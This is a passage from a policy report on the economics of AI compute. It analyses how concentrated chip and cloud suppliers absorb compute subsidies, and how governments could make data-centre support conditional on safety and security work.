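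A spending floor that treats both kinds of safety work alike would therefore be a mistake, because developers would meet it first with the reliability work that their customers already reward. A floor or subsidy limited to work on catastrophic risks would be harder to define, but it would target the work that competition gives developers the least reason to do on their own.

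## How concentrated chip and cloud suppliers change the result

In the race models, a developer can buy as much compute as it is willing to pay for. In December 2026 this is only partly true, because the companies that make AI chips and memory have promised much of their output years ahead. These companies are also few and very profitable. A subsidy for compute buyers may therefore end up with the sellers, while a floor on safety spending can move chips to safety work even if chip production doesn't increase.

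### Who makes and owns AI compute

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Position | Profit margin, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SK Hynix | Almost half of high-bandwidth memory | 80% (operating) |
| Chip making | TSMC | 72.5% of contract chipmaking | 66.4% (gross) |
| Chip design | Nvidia | 62.5% of AI computing power shipped | 74.8% (gross) |
| Cloud and data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI compute | Varies |

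The bank Nomura estimated the memory share, as reported in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). TSMC's share comes from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Nvidia's share is Epoch AI's estimate for April to June, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. The cloud figure is for the end of 2025 and comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The margins come from SK Hynix (2026), Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* and Nvidia.

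Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. Nvidia's is about 75 percent, so its customers pay about four times what its products cost to make. Operating margin also deducts research, sales and administration. Nvidia's is 67 percent, lower than SK Hynix's.

The runners-up are much closer to the leader in chip design than in manufacturing. Google accounts for 25.4 percent of the computing power shipped, Amazon for 4.6 percent and AMD for 4.1 percent, though Epoch AI warns that the data are quite uncertain. Samsung is second in contract chipmaking with only 5.9 percent of the market, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The article also reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre production lines are running at full capacity.

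Memory is probably the tightest stage. SK Hynix says demand for its high-bandwidth memory is twice what it can deliver and its volumes are "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). It expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. SK Hynix isn't a neutral forecaster, since it gains if buyers believe this, but long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

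Chip rents also rose through most of the year, although they normally fall as chips age. Between January and late October, the rent for Nvidia's H200 rose by 160 percent, for the newer B200 by 120 percent and for the older H100 by 35 percent, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 then fell by 10 percent in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. The article also reports Elon Musk's observation that large, well-connected blocks of chips are still getting more expensive, while blocks of fewer than about 5,000 are getting cheaper.

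### How buyers and sellers divide a subsidy

When many sellers compete, pass-through depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1 percent. For a small subsidy,

pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

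The subsidy opens a gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Purchases grow as the buyer's price falls, production grows as the seller's price rises, and the two must grow by the same amount. If demand is twice as responsive to price as supply, the buyer's price moves only half as far as the seller's, so buyers get a third of the subsidy. In this model, it makes no difference whether the government sends the money to the buyer or the seller.

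A monopolist has no rivals to undercut it, so it can charge the most profitable price. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, nobody would pay more than $70,000, and sales rise by 1,000 chips for each $1,000 off that price. (The numbers are invented to give a 75 percent margin like Nvidia's.) The monopolist charges $40,000 and sells 30,000 chips. If the government pays buyers $10,000 per chip, the monopolist raises its price to $45,000, and buyers pay $35,000 after the subsidy. Buyers save $5,000 per chip, or half the subsidy, as they always do when a monopolist faces straight-line demand and the cost of making another chip is constant.

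When a subsidy passes through two monopolists in succession, such as a chip designer and a cloud company, buyers get a quarter of it. The designer takes half by charging the cloud company more, and the cloud company passes on half of what remains. A company that both designs chips and rents them out, as Google does, adds one markup instead of the two that separate monopolists would add.

Other demand curves give a very different answer. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Pfleiderer pointed out in *A Note on the Effect of Cost Changes on Prices* (1983) that a monopolist facing a constant demand elasticity e changes its price by e / (e − 1) times any change in its cost, which is more than the cost change itself. If e is 2, the monopolist charges twice its cost, so a subsidy that lowers its cost by $1,000 lowers its price by $2,000.

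| Market | Buyer's net price after a $1,000 subsidy | Seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| Many sellers, supply as responsive as demand | Falls by $500 | Rises by $500 |
| One monopolist, straight-line demand | Falls by $500 | Rises by $500 |
| Two monopolists in succession, straight-line demand | Falls by $250 | Rises by $750 |
| One monopolist, constant elasticity of 2 | Falls by $2,000 | Falls by $1,000 |
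| Fixed supply | No change | Rises by $1,000 |

Nobody seems to have measured the shape of demand for AI chips, so the monopoly rows are possibilities more than predictions. If Nvidia charges four times its cost, the constant-elasticity case requires an elasticity of about 1.33. Nvidia would then respond to a $1,000 subsidy by cutting its own price by $3,000, which is hard to believe when it can't fill its orders.

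Most actual subsidies are a percentage of the price, and with straight-line demand these leave buyers much worse off than a flat payment would. A 30 percent credit covers 30 cents of every dollar that the monopolist adds to its price. In the example, the monopolist would charge $55,000, buyers would pay $38,500 after the refund, and sales would rise by only 1,500 chips. The treasury would pay about $520 million, and the monopolist's profit would rise by almost as much. A flat payment of $14,000 per chip would cost about the same and raise sales by 7,000. With constant elasticity, a percentage credit leaves the monopolist's price unchanged, so buyers get the full 30 percent. A government that doesn't know which demand curve it faces therefore has some reason to prefer a fixed sum per unit of computing power.

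Market power is also an argument for subsidies, since a monopolist produces too little. The $10,000 payment costs the public $350 million, while buyers gain $162.5 million and the monopolist gains $325 million. The total gain of $487.5 million exceeds the cost, but most of it goes to the monopolist.

### When there are no more chips to buy

Suppose the industry can make 100 units of compute this year whatever anyone pays, and the price is 1. The government gives every buyer a 30 percent credit. Buyers together still get 100 units, so their net price has to stay at 1, and the seller's price rises to

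1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.43.

That is a 43 percent increase, and the whole public cost of 43 goes to suppliers. The credit adds no compute.

A safety spending floor doesn't need public money to move compute to safety. If developers use all 100 available units of compute and the law raises their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, 20 units move to safety from capability research and serving customers.

The floor can still change the price of chips. With unit-elastic demand and no safety compute before the law, the price stays at 1. If developers respond twice as strongly to price, they cut back so much on capability research that the price falls by 13 percent and chip makers bear part of the burden. If they respond half as strongly, the price rises by a third. In all three cases, developers end up with 75 units of capabilities compute and 25 of safety compute.

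The shortage also stops the subsidy from cancelling the floor's effect. When chip makers could supply any quantity at a constant price, a 25 percent credit on all compute offset the effect of a 25 percent floor on capability research. With a fixed supply, the credit raises the price of chips by a third and leaves the division between capability and safety research at 75 and 25. This suits people who want the floor to slow capability research. But the credit no longer compensates developers for the floor, because the money goes to chip makers, so it can't win the support of developers, who were the ones objecting to the law.

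In a shortage, a credit for safety compute alone can still shift chips from capabilities to safety by making safety relatively cheaper, provided that the floor doesn't bind. Suppose developers start with 5 units for safety and 95 for capabilities, at a price of 1 per unit, and their demand for each is separate and unit-elastic. A 30 percent safety credit then raises safety compute to 7 units and the price of chips by 2 percent. The public cost is 2.1, or a little over 1 for each unit moved.

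### Subsidies that reach only some buyers

Developers have other users of compute to outbid. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

Suppose these developers have 40 of the 100 units and everyone else has 60, including 4 units that universities and non-profits use for safety research. All buyers have fixed budgets. A 30 percent credit for the developers alone raises the chip price by 17 percent. The developers' compute rises by 8.8 units to 48.8, and the other users lose the same amount because they can buy less at the higher price.

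If developers give 5 percent of their compute to safety, the subsidy raises their safety compute from 2 to 2.4 units but lowers that of university and non-profit groups from 4 to 3.4. Total safety compute therefore falls slightly, even though every developer uses more of it. With a 25 percent floor, the subsidy raises the total from 14 to 15.6 units, so the floor and the subsidy are complements again. However, the subsidy also raises the developers' capabilities compute from 30 to 36.6 units.

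If only the universities and non-profits get the 30 percent discount, they get 5.6 units instead of 4, the chip price rises by less than 2 percent, and they keep about 94 percent of the subsidy. Supply to a small group can be very elastic even when total supply is fixed, because the group needs only a few chips from everyone else. If Musk is right that small blocks of chips are getting cheaper, a compute voucher may currently buy even more, because a university would rarely rent thousands of chips at once.

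The earlier predictions about stacked subsidies drew on the British research-subsidy studies, which suggested that grants and tax credits reinforce each other at companies short of cash. But when compute is scarce, a constrained lab's extra chips come mostly from another user, so subsidies that give the lab more compute may add almost nothing to the country's total. A study that compares subsidised with unsubsidised companies would miss this. In the example with the 30 percent credit for developers, it would find that developers have 43 percent more compute than if their use had changed in proportion to other users', even though the total hasn't changed.

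Suppliers have also eased some of developers' cash shortage. Hindustan Times reports that Broadcom is backing $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases Google's chips. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A developer with this support is waiting for chips more than for a loan, so a second subsidy is less likely to enable its next project.

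Two subsidies for cloud companies would probably have diminishing returns, as discussed in the earlier section, and a chip shortage makes this worse. If only American buyers receive a subsidy, they can still attract chips from abroad, which may be what the government wants. But American companies then pay the higher chip price too. The Carnegie model leaves out this effect because it changes one condition at a time for a single data centre.

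### What earlier subsidies did to prices

The best-known evidence comes from Austan Goolsbee's *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998), which compares American equipment prices across several decades of changing tax credits. A 10 percent credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent for several years, so suppliers took between a third and two thirds of the credit's value. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs, little competition from imports, or many buyers who could use the credit. Goolsbee estimated the short-run elasticity of supply at about 1.

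AI chips are backlogged in 2026 and have few substitutes, so one would expect suppliers to keep at least as large a share of a credit as Goolsbee found.

Later work disputes the size of the effect. In *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?* (1998), Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard found that one country's tax credit had hardly moved prices set in a world market. In *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment* (1999), Karl Whelan argued that American credits had coincided with jumps in the cost of materials, and that the price effect mostly disappears after accounting for those jumps. In *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (2008), Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro found that the faster write-offs of the early 2000s sharply raised investment in the favoured equipment but not its measured price, and estimated a supply elasticity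 between 6 and 14.

These studies are partly compatible. A large company can order ordinary machines from many factories in many countries, and the American economy was weak in the early 2000s, so manufacturers probably had spare capacity. The world-market argument is also weaker for AI chips, because American cloud companies make up so much of world demand that an American subsidy can raise the world price. Goolsbee's estimate therefore seems a better guide for the next few years than House and Shapiro's, although neither studied a product that had sold out years ahead.

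Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found a similar effect in the labor market. It concluded that part of federal research funding goes to higher salaries, because most research spending is on salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the resulting research by 30 to 50 percent. Salaries also rise at companies that receive no public money, so those companies can afford fewer researchers.

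A safety floor measured in dollars would run into this problem even if chips were plentiful. Suppose 1,000 people can do good safety research and companies pay them $1 billion in total. A law that doubles this spending within a year could result in 1,100 researchers paid $1.8 million each. Developers can retrain their own staff, as Anthropic has been doing, so the supply of safety researchers should be more elastic than the supply of physicists was. But universities and non-profits would have to match the higher salaries or lose people.

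### What changes as capacity grows

The next table again combines a 25 percent floor with a 30 percent credit on all compute, but varies the elasticity of supply. As before, demand is unit-elastic and developers get no benefit from safety compute. With the floor alone, developers use 75 units of compute for capabilities and 25 for safety. The public cost is about 43 in every row.

| Supply elasticity | Chip price | Capabilities compute | Safety compute | Public cost per unit of compute added |
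|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 75 | 25 | No units added |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 81 | 27 | 5.8 |
| 1 (Goolsbee's estimate) | 1.20 | 90 | 30 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 98 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 107 | 36 | 1.0 |

Supply becomes more elastic over time, because a chip maker that can't produce more this year can finish another plant in a few years. The effects of the same two laws could therefore shift from those in the table's top rows to those in the lower rows. In 2027 the credit would mainly enrich suppliers and hardly weaken the floor. By the early 2030s it could undo the floor's effect on capability research, even if neither law changed. A legislature could prepare by reducing the credit as chip prices fall, or by raising the floor on the same schedule.

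The main argument against worrying about suppliers' profits is that they pay for new plants. Some evidence supports this. TSMC invested $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and it may also pay suppliers in advance to help them expand, according to Tom's Hardware. On this view, a subsidy that raises prices today encourages suppliers to build more capacity, and buyers get their share of the subsidy later.

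The argument is stronger for expected profits than for present ones. SK Hynix has 98.7 trillion won more in cash than it owes, and plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders this year. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter. SK Hynix explains that the difficulty of the latest production processes and the time it takes to build a plant are limiting expansion, so more cash won't make these companies build faster. Confidence in prices five years from now could persuade them to plan another plant. A two-year credit for buyers would end before such a plant opened. A permanent one might have some effect, and so might the chip factory credit, which pays for new capacity and doesn't raise the price of chips that would exist anyway.

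The formula depends on the elasticity of supply, meaning how much faster supply would grow if prices were higher, and rapid growth alone doesn't show that supply is elastic. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year and the company forecasts growth of about 75 percent for the next one, so supply is clearly growing. But a memory maker that is already building as fast as it can may double its output and still be close to the top row.

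Suppliers might also keep less of a subsidy because buyers can turn to rival chips. If Nvidia raised its price by the full amount of the subsidy, a cloud company could order more from AMD or use more chips of its own design. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that about three quarters of Google's compute already comes from chips it designed. Nvidia's largest customers can also bargain, because four or five of them account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. But switching is slow and costly, and Nvidia's share of computing power has been at least 58 percent in every quarter since the start of 2025.

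Competition among chip designers also doesn't relieve the shortages they share. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and supplies its rivals, and AI chips of all brands need fast memory. If designers compete harder while memory stays scarce, profit shifts from them to memory makers. This may already be happening. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent this quarter, because its components cost more and it is honouring prices it agreed earlier. An American subsidy for buyers of compute could therefore end up largely as profit for a memory maker in South Korea.

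A buyer who already has a fixed-price contract keeps the whole subsidy until the contract ends, so a new credit would look like a success in its first months. Nvidia plans new prices for its next financial year, which begins in early 2027.

### A supplier with two prices

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market further down the supply chain, where one provider sells access to its AI model to two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants. The firms pay the provider to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. The provider charges one price for fine-tuning and another each time a customer uses the finished product. More data makes a better product, but the provider's compute costs and the firms' costs of preparing data rise with the square of the amount of data.

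Several Chinese cities already subsidize compute of this kind. Beijing covers up to 30 percent of the cost and Shenzhen up to 50 percent. In the model, such a subsidy goes to the provider and always raises its profit. It also always helps consumers, because the provider charges less for fine-tuning, the firms use more data, and their products improve. The firms can lose, because the provider may raise the price of using its AI model and because the firms have to prepare more data to keep up with each other.

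Qian and his co-authors call the subsidy cost-effective if consumers gain more than it costs the public. That happens only when compute and data preparation are cheap enough before the subsidy and the subsidy rate isn't too high. The next table shows the results of the paper's formulas for a 50 percent subsidy. In its invented settings, both kinds of competition have strength 1, the model's quality before fine-tuning is 0, the cost of preparing data is 0.6, and the compute cost is 0.2 in one case and 2 in the other.

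| Gain per dollar of public cost | Cheap compute | Expensive compute |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $1.08 | $0.54 |
| Provider | $0.87 | $0.61 |
| The two firms together | $0.24 | −$0.05 |
| Total | $2.19 | $1.10 |

When compute is expensive, the subsidy buys little additional data, and consumers gain about half of what taxpayers spend. In this example, consumer gains and profits together still slightly exceed the subsidy's cost. Whether the subsidy is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a government cares who gets the money. A finance ministry may not want to spend a dollar to raise a model provider's profit by 61 cents.

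The authors also describe compute subsidies and measures that encourage price competition as complementary, meaning that one tends to work where the other fails. Price competition helps consumers when costs are high but can hurt them when costs are low, because firms then invest less in quality. The authors don't show that each policy raises the other's effect. Their model has no limit on the number of chips, so it probably overstates how well the subsidy would work in the present shortage. It also doesn't include safety spending.

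### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Some of these companies also invest in the two developers. According to an opinion article in The American Prospect that draws on a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission report, a cloud company invests billions in a developer, much of it as credits for its own cloud, and then records the developer's use of those credits as revenue. Gertz and Kilcrease worry that such deals could further concentrate the market.

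The American Prospect concludes that these deals manufacture a significant part of the demand for compute. Rising rents for old chips suggest that somebody wants them, but they don't settle the question, because developers spending investors' money also bid for chips. For subsidies, the form of the credit matters more than whether the demand is manufactured. Suppose a developer receives a $1 billion credit at the cloud company's list prices, and the compute costs the cloud company $400 million to provide. A tax break then cuts that cost to $360 million. The developer can't spend the credit at a cheaper rival, so unless the list price falls, it gets the same amount of compute as before and the cloud company keeps the $40 million. If the credit were for a fixed number of chip-hours, the cloud company would still keep the savings, but the developer would be protected from a price increase.

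If the government subsidises the developer directly, the cloud company can benefit by charging more for compute. If it owns a quarter of the developer, a quarter of the gain belongs to it even if it doesn't raise its prices.

Such ties also make it easier to meet a safety minimum by overpaying for safety compute. Suppose a developer buys 100 million chip-hours at $5 each and must spend $100 million of that on safety, which buys 20 million hours at the normal price. The cloud company could instead charge $10 an hour for safety compute and $4.44 for the rest. The developer would still pay $500 million in total, but would need only 10 million hours of safety compute to comply. A 30 percent safety credit would also refund it $30 million on compute worth $50 million. Any buyer and seller could agree to this, but it is simpler for companies that already exchange shares for compute at prices nobody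 else pays.

Counting chip-hours solves the problem for a floor. A tax credit also requires a price, so the law could require developers to value safety compute at what an unrelated customer would pay, much as tax authorities do for trade between companies with the same owner. There is not yet a single clear market price. In mid-October, an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A developer allowed to use the advertised price would report 29 percent more safety spending for the same work.

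## Funding that is conditional on safety

In a chip shortage, most of a compute subsidy can end up as profit for suppliers, and the public gets little new compute for its money. A government can still get safety or security work in return by making the subsidy conditional on it. Unlike a spending floor, this condition binds only the companies that accept the subsidy, so the government has to offer enough to make accepting worthwhile.

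### What a company will agree to

A company gains from accepting conditional support if

value of the support > cost of the extra work − value of that work to the company.

A company will accept conditional funding only if the support is worth at least as much as the net cost of meeting the conditions. Economists call this the participation condition. Suppose support is worth $100 million to a company, and the required security work costs $130 million but would prevent $20 million of losses. The company refuses the support because the net cost of $110 million exceeds it.

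The Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimates the value of several kinds of support for a 100-megawatt American data centre, and the next table shows how much each could buy. The table assumes that opening a year sooner is worth as much as a year's delay costs. Since 5 percent more revenue is worth about $850 million to the site, permanently giving up 1 percent of its chip time costs about $170 million. The last column spreads the support over twelve years at the model's 6 percent return and ignores tax relief on the spending. The conversions are this report's own calculations.

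| Offer | Value, $m | Most compute the owner would give up | The same, if safety work is worth 60 cents per dollar to it | Or yearly spending on staff and audits, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off | 61 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 7 |
| State tax incentives | 338 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 40 |
| Connection a year sooner | 543 | 3.2% | 8.0% | 65 |
| All three | 942 | 5.5% | 13.9% | 112 |

The three offers together can't pay for a large share of the site's compute. Giving up 25 percent of it, the minimum that AI Futures Project suggests for safety, would cost the owner about $4.25 billion. But $65 million a year pays for many guards, background checks and outside audits, so conditional funding suits obligations that cost little compared with the site. The limits also depend on the market. If chip rents halved and hardware prices stayed the same, the state incentives could buy about 4 percent of the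 compute instead of 2.

Companies that need the support least will turn it down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about 30 months to start operating if it waits for the grid and about 18 months if it begins with its own power. A government that offers a grid connection within 18 months therefore saves a year for a project that would have waited for the grid, but no time for one that would have started with its own power. xAI, for example, started its Colossus 1 data centre with mobile gas generators, so a safety condition attached to grid access would have had little influence on it.

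A company that already does the required work accepts the support and changes nothing, so the support produces no additional safety work. A stricter condition raises safety spending by each company that accepts, but fewer companies accept. Suppose ten companies value a fast connection at $100 million, $200 million and so on up to $1 billion. If the condition costs $100 million, all ten accept and together spend $1 billion on safety. At $500 million, six accept and spend $3 billion. At $900 million, only two accept, and the total falls to $1.8 billion.

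The company that gets the support may also not be the one that has to do the safety work. A cloud company benefits when its data centre opens early, but its tenant decides how to train and test the models. If the safety work costs the tenant $300 million, the cloud company can cover that by lowering the rent and still keep $243 million of the $543 million gain. The government has to make sure that the lease passes the obligation on to the tenant, or the cloud company will be promising work that it doesn't control.

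### What governments offer and what they ask for

The CHIPS Act is the main American precedent. IFP draws on it for Special Compute Zones, where companies would build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* draws on it too, but would attach conditions to every kind of federal support for data centres. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would attach a condition to one tax break.

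| Design | Offer | Main conditions | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | Money for chip factories | Limits on expansion and research partnerships involving countries such as China; protection of manufacturing secrets | Commerce Department | Repayment of up to the full award |
| Special Compute Zones | Land, faster permits, loans, priority for scarce power equipment | Security against state-backed hackers | Certification and government red teams, which stage test attacks | IFP cites CHIPS clawbacks as a precedent |
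| AI Now's conditions | Existing support only | Payment of all power costs, renewable energy, labour standards, no state or local tax breaks, no share buybacks | Agencies, using independent data such as payroll records and audited power bills | Automatic repayment in proportion to the breach; exclusion after repeated breaches |
| Warner's bill | Immediate write-off | A Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a green building standard, or an equivalent | Building certifiers | Slower write-off |

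The chip tax credit also has a clawback, which is a right to take support back. A company that significantly expands chip production in China within ten years can lose the whole credit.

AI Now finds the conditions on CHIPS grants too weak, and its example of share buybacks shows why some are hard to enforce. The law forbids companies to spend grant money on buying back their own shares, but a company can spend the grant on a factory it would have built anyway and use the money this frees up for buybacks. BAE Systems received one of the first awards, worth $35 million, in the middle of a buyback programme worth billions. A requirement to spend safety grants on safety research would have the same loophole if the company could cut its own safety budget.

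Governments can also drop conditions later. In August 2025 the United States converted Intel's unpaid chip awards into a stake of about 10 percent in the company, and it dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion already paid. A company that expects such renegotiation has less reason to take its obligations seriously.

Special Compute Zones would give the government much more to bargain with. A 5-gigawatt cluster is fifty times the size of Carnegie's example, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that most costs grow roughly in proportion to size. If the benefit does too, opening a year sooner would be worth about $27 billion. In return, IFP wants companies to meet a long list of federal security standards, but considers these only a baseline because none fully protects an AI data centre against the most capable attackers. The government would therefore help design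 secure sites, screen staff and test the defences.

Good security makes a model harder to steal but doesn't make it safe. With $27 billion at stake, a zone's conditions could probably also include safety work, such as outside testing before a company uses a new model internally. IFP's proposal concentrates on preventing theft, which is easier to test. A red team either succeeds or fails at breaking in, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether alignment research has succeeded.

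AI Now would prefer to repeal federal tax breaks for AI companies, and it doesn't want its proposed conditions to justify new support. The conditions cover energy, water, labour and corporate finance, but not the safety of models. The ban on state and local tax breaks illustrates the participation condition. If the write-off were a data centre's only federal support, the owner would gain $61 million by accepting it and lose $338 million in state incentives. The owner would therefore decline the write-off and avoid all the other conditions too. AI Now might not mind, since the treasury would keep the money, but the conditions would not have changed the company's behaviour.

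AI Now and IFP also disagree about what governments may offer. IFP considers using defence law to override some state and local restrictions, while AI Now would require every subsidised data centre to obtain all state and local approvals.

### Conditions on the immediate write-off

Warner's bill applies to data centres that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI, but Lautz and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how to measure that share. Obtaining the LEED rating is enough to keep the write-off, and the bill has no special rule for recovering the tax benefit if the building's performance later declines. In their central estimate, Lautz and colleagues assume that only 10 percent of otherwise affected data centres will have the rating.

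A legislator could replace the green building rating with a safety audit, but the write-off would still be worth only $61 million to Carnegie's example site. The same bill requires data centres of 25 megawatts or more to report their water and energy use, whether or not the owner wants the write-off. Knowing violations carry fines of up to $100,000 a day.

Other proposals would remove the write-off without offering a way to keep it. Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet introduced a House bill in September, described in Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026). It would affect data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee next year, would go further. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic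 Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) combines removing several tax breaks with a new tax on data-centre revenue at a "low single-digit rate".

If Congress removes the write-off, it can no longer use it as a reward for safety work. But a new tax would create a larger reward, because the government could exempt companies that do this work. A 3 percent tax on revenue would cost Carnegie's example site about $510 million, more than eight times the value of the write-off. An exemption could buy up to 3 percent of the site's compute without any public spending. Wyden's proposal has no such exemption. It would also put the most pressure on operators with thin margins. If a company's profit is 10 percent of revenue, the 4 percent revenue tax in Lautz and colleagues' example would take 40 percent of that profit.

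None of these proposals is law. In *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects their sponsors to reintroduce them in January and thinks Congress is more likely to include some of them in a larger bill than to pass them separately. A highway spending bill is one possibility, because Congress has to find over $100 billion to pay for it.

### Two approaches outside the United States

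Australia has promised faster regulatory treatment for AI data centres that serve its "national interests", for example by funding renewable energy and sharing benefits with local communities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend this kind of incentive because it offers companies time instead of money. But because the government can't take back the time saved once a data centre has opened, it would have to write the obligations into the permit, where regulators can enforce them for as long as the site operates.

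Britain has a public compute programme that is conditional on safety. The government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders. The project offers grants of up to £1 million and cloud time for approved alignment research. Researchers use the compute gradually, so if a project goes wrong, a funder can stop supplying it and doesn't have to recover money already spent. But the scheme is tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget, and it doesn't require any developer to change how it trains its models.

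### Paying for what the law already requires

A condition adds little if it repeats a legal duty. The permitting bill that the Senate approved after the midterms, by 62 votes to 33, would make data centres that need more than 20 megawatts pay a larger share of the grid costs they cause, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. If the bill becomes law, AI Now's condition that companies pay all their power costs, and Carnegie's idea of a fast lane for companies that pay for grid upgrades, would partly reward companies for payments the law already requires.

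Government funding for safety could pay for work that the law already requires. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, as Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Suppose a government pays a developer $50 million for safety measures that cost $50 million, but the law already requires $40 million of them. The government gets only $10 million of new safety work, and the other $40 million covers costs the developer would have had to pay anyway.

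Funding conditions that repeat a legal duty can still improve enforcement. SB 53's fines are limited to $1 million per violation, so a developer that also stood to lose $338 million in tax incentives would have a much stronger reason to comply. The government would gain the most by requiring recipients to comply with the law and to do additional safety work beyond it.

Several funders can also pay for the same work. If a federal loan and a state exemption each require 3 percent of compute for safety, a company can meet both with the same 3 percent unless one of the contracts says otherwise. If the law already requires 5 percent, neither condition requires anything more. IFP's security list has a similar overlap, since several of its standards cover the same kinds of sensitive data. Funders can sensibly share one audit to avoid duplicate paperwork, and counting the same safety work toward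 several conditions is a problem only if each funder thinks it is paying for something extra.

The permitting bill would also give away some of the time savings that IFP wants to trade. If the bill saves every project three months, a zone that would have opened a site a year sooner would now open it only nine months sooner. By Carnegie's figures, that reduces the value of the offer from $543 million to about $365 million. Local opposition has the opposite effect, because companies should be willing to do more in return for permission as it becomes harder to get. Akin reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November.

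### Competition between governments

A company that can build elsewhere compares the conditional offer with its best alternative, not with having no support. Before accounting for war in the region, Carnegie's example site is worth about $350 million more in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. An American offer to connect the site a year sooner must first make up that difference, so the most the government can ask for in return falls from $543 million to $193 million. In Carnegie's short-war scenario, the site is worth less in the Emirates than in the United States, and the limit returns to $543 million.

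India offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data-centre operators that serve global customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. The holiday doesn't depend on safety work, so it makes demanding conditions harder to sustain in other countries. The United States has an unusual advantage because it can attach conditions to chip exports as well as to sites at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that allies negotiate preferential access to chips together with shared standards, such as rules for data-centre security. A company would then face similar conditions in every participating country.

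American states compete in the same way. *End of tax breaks could redraw US data center map* (Donnellan, 2026) calls tax incentives a key factor in where large operators build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider them less important than speed, but they could still decide the choice between two states where building takes equally long. If Virginia asked for safety work in return for its sales tax exemption and Ohio didn't, some projects would move to Ohio.

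Senator Bernie Moreno's proposal would end this competition. It would impose a federal tax of 100 percent on any state or local incentive, as Staver (2026) reports in *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*. A state exemption worth $338 million would then be worth nothing to the company, so the state couldn't ask for anything in return. Federal conditions would become more effective, because states could no longer attract companies with unconditional money. Congress could also exempt from the tax any incentive that meets a national safety standard, so states could compete only with conditional support.

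A state that taxes every data centre doesn't weaken its own bargain in this way. In July 2026 Virginia began charging data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it can keep up to $600 million a year, according to Techstrong IT. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) values the state's sales tax exemption at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, so Virginia takes back up to about 30 percent of it. But a data centre owes the electricity tax even if it declines the exemption, so the exemption is worth as much as before to a company in Virginia. The tax may still persuade some companies to build elsewhere.

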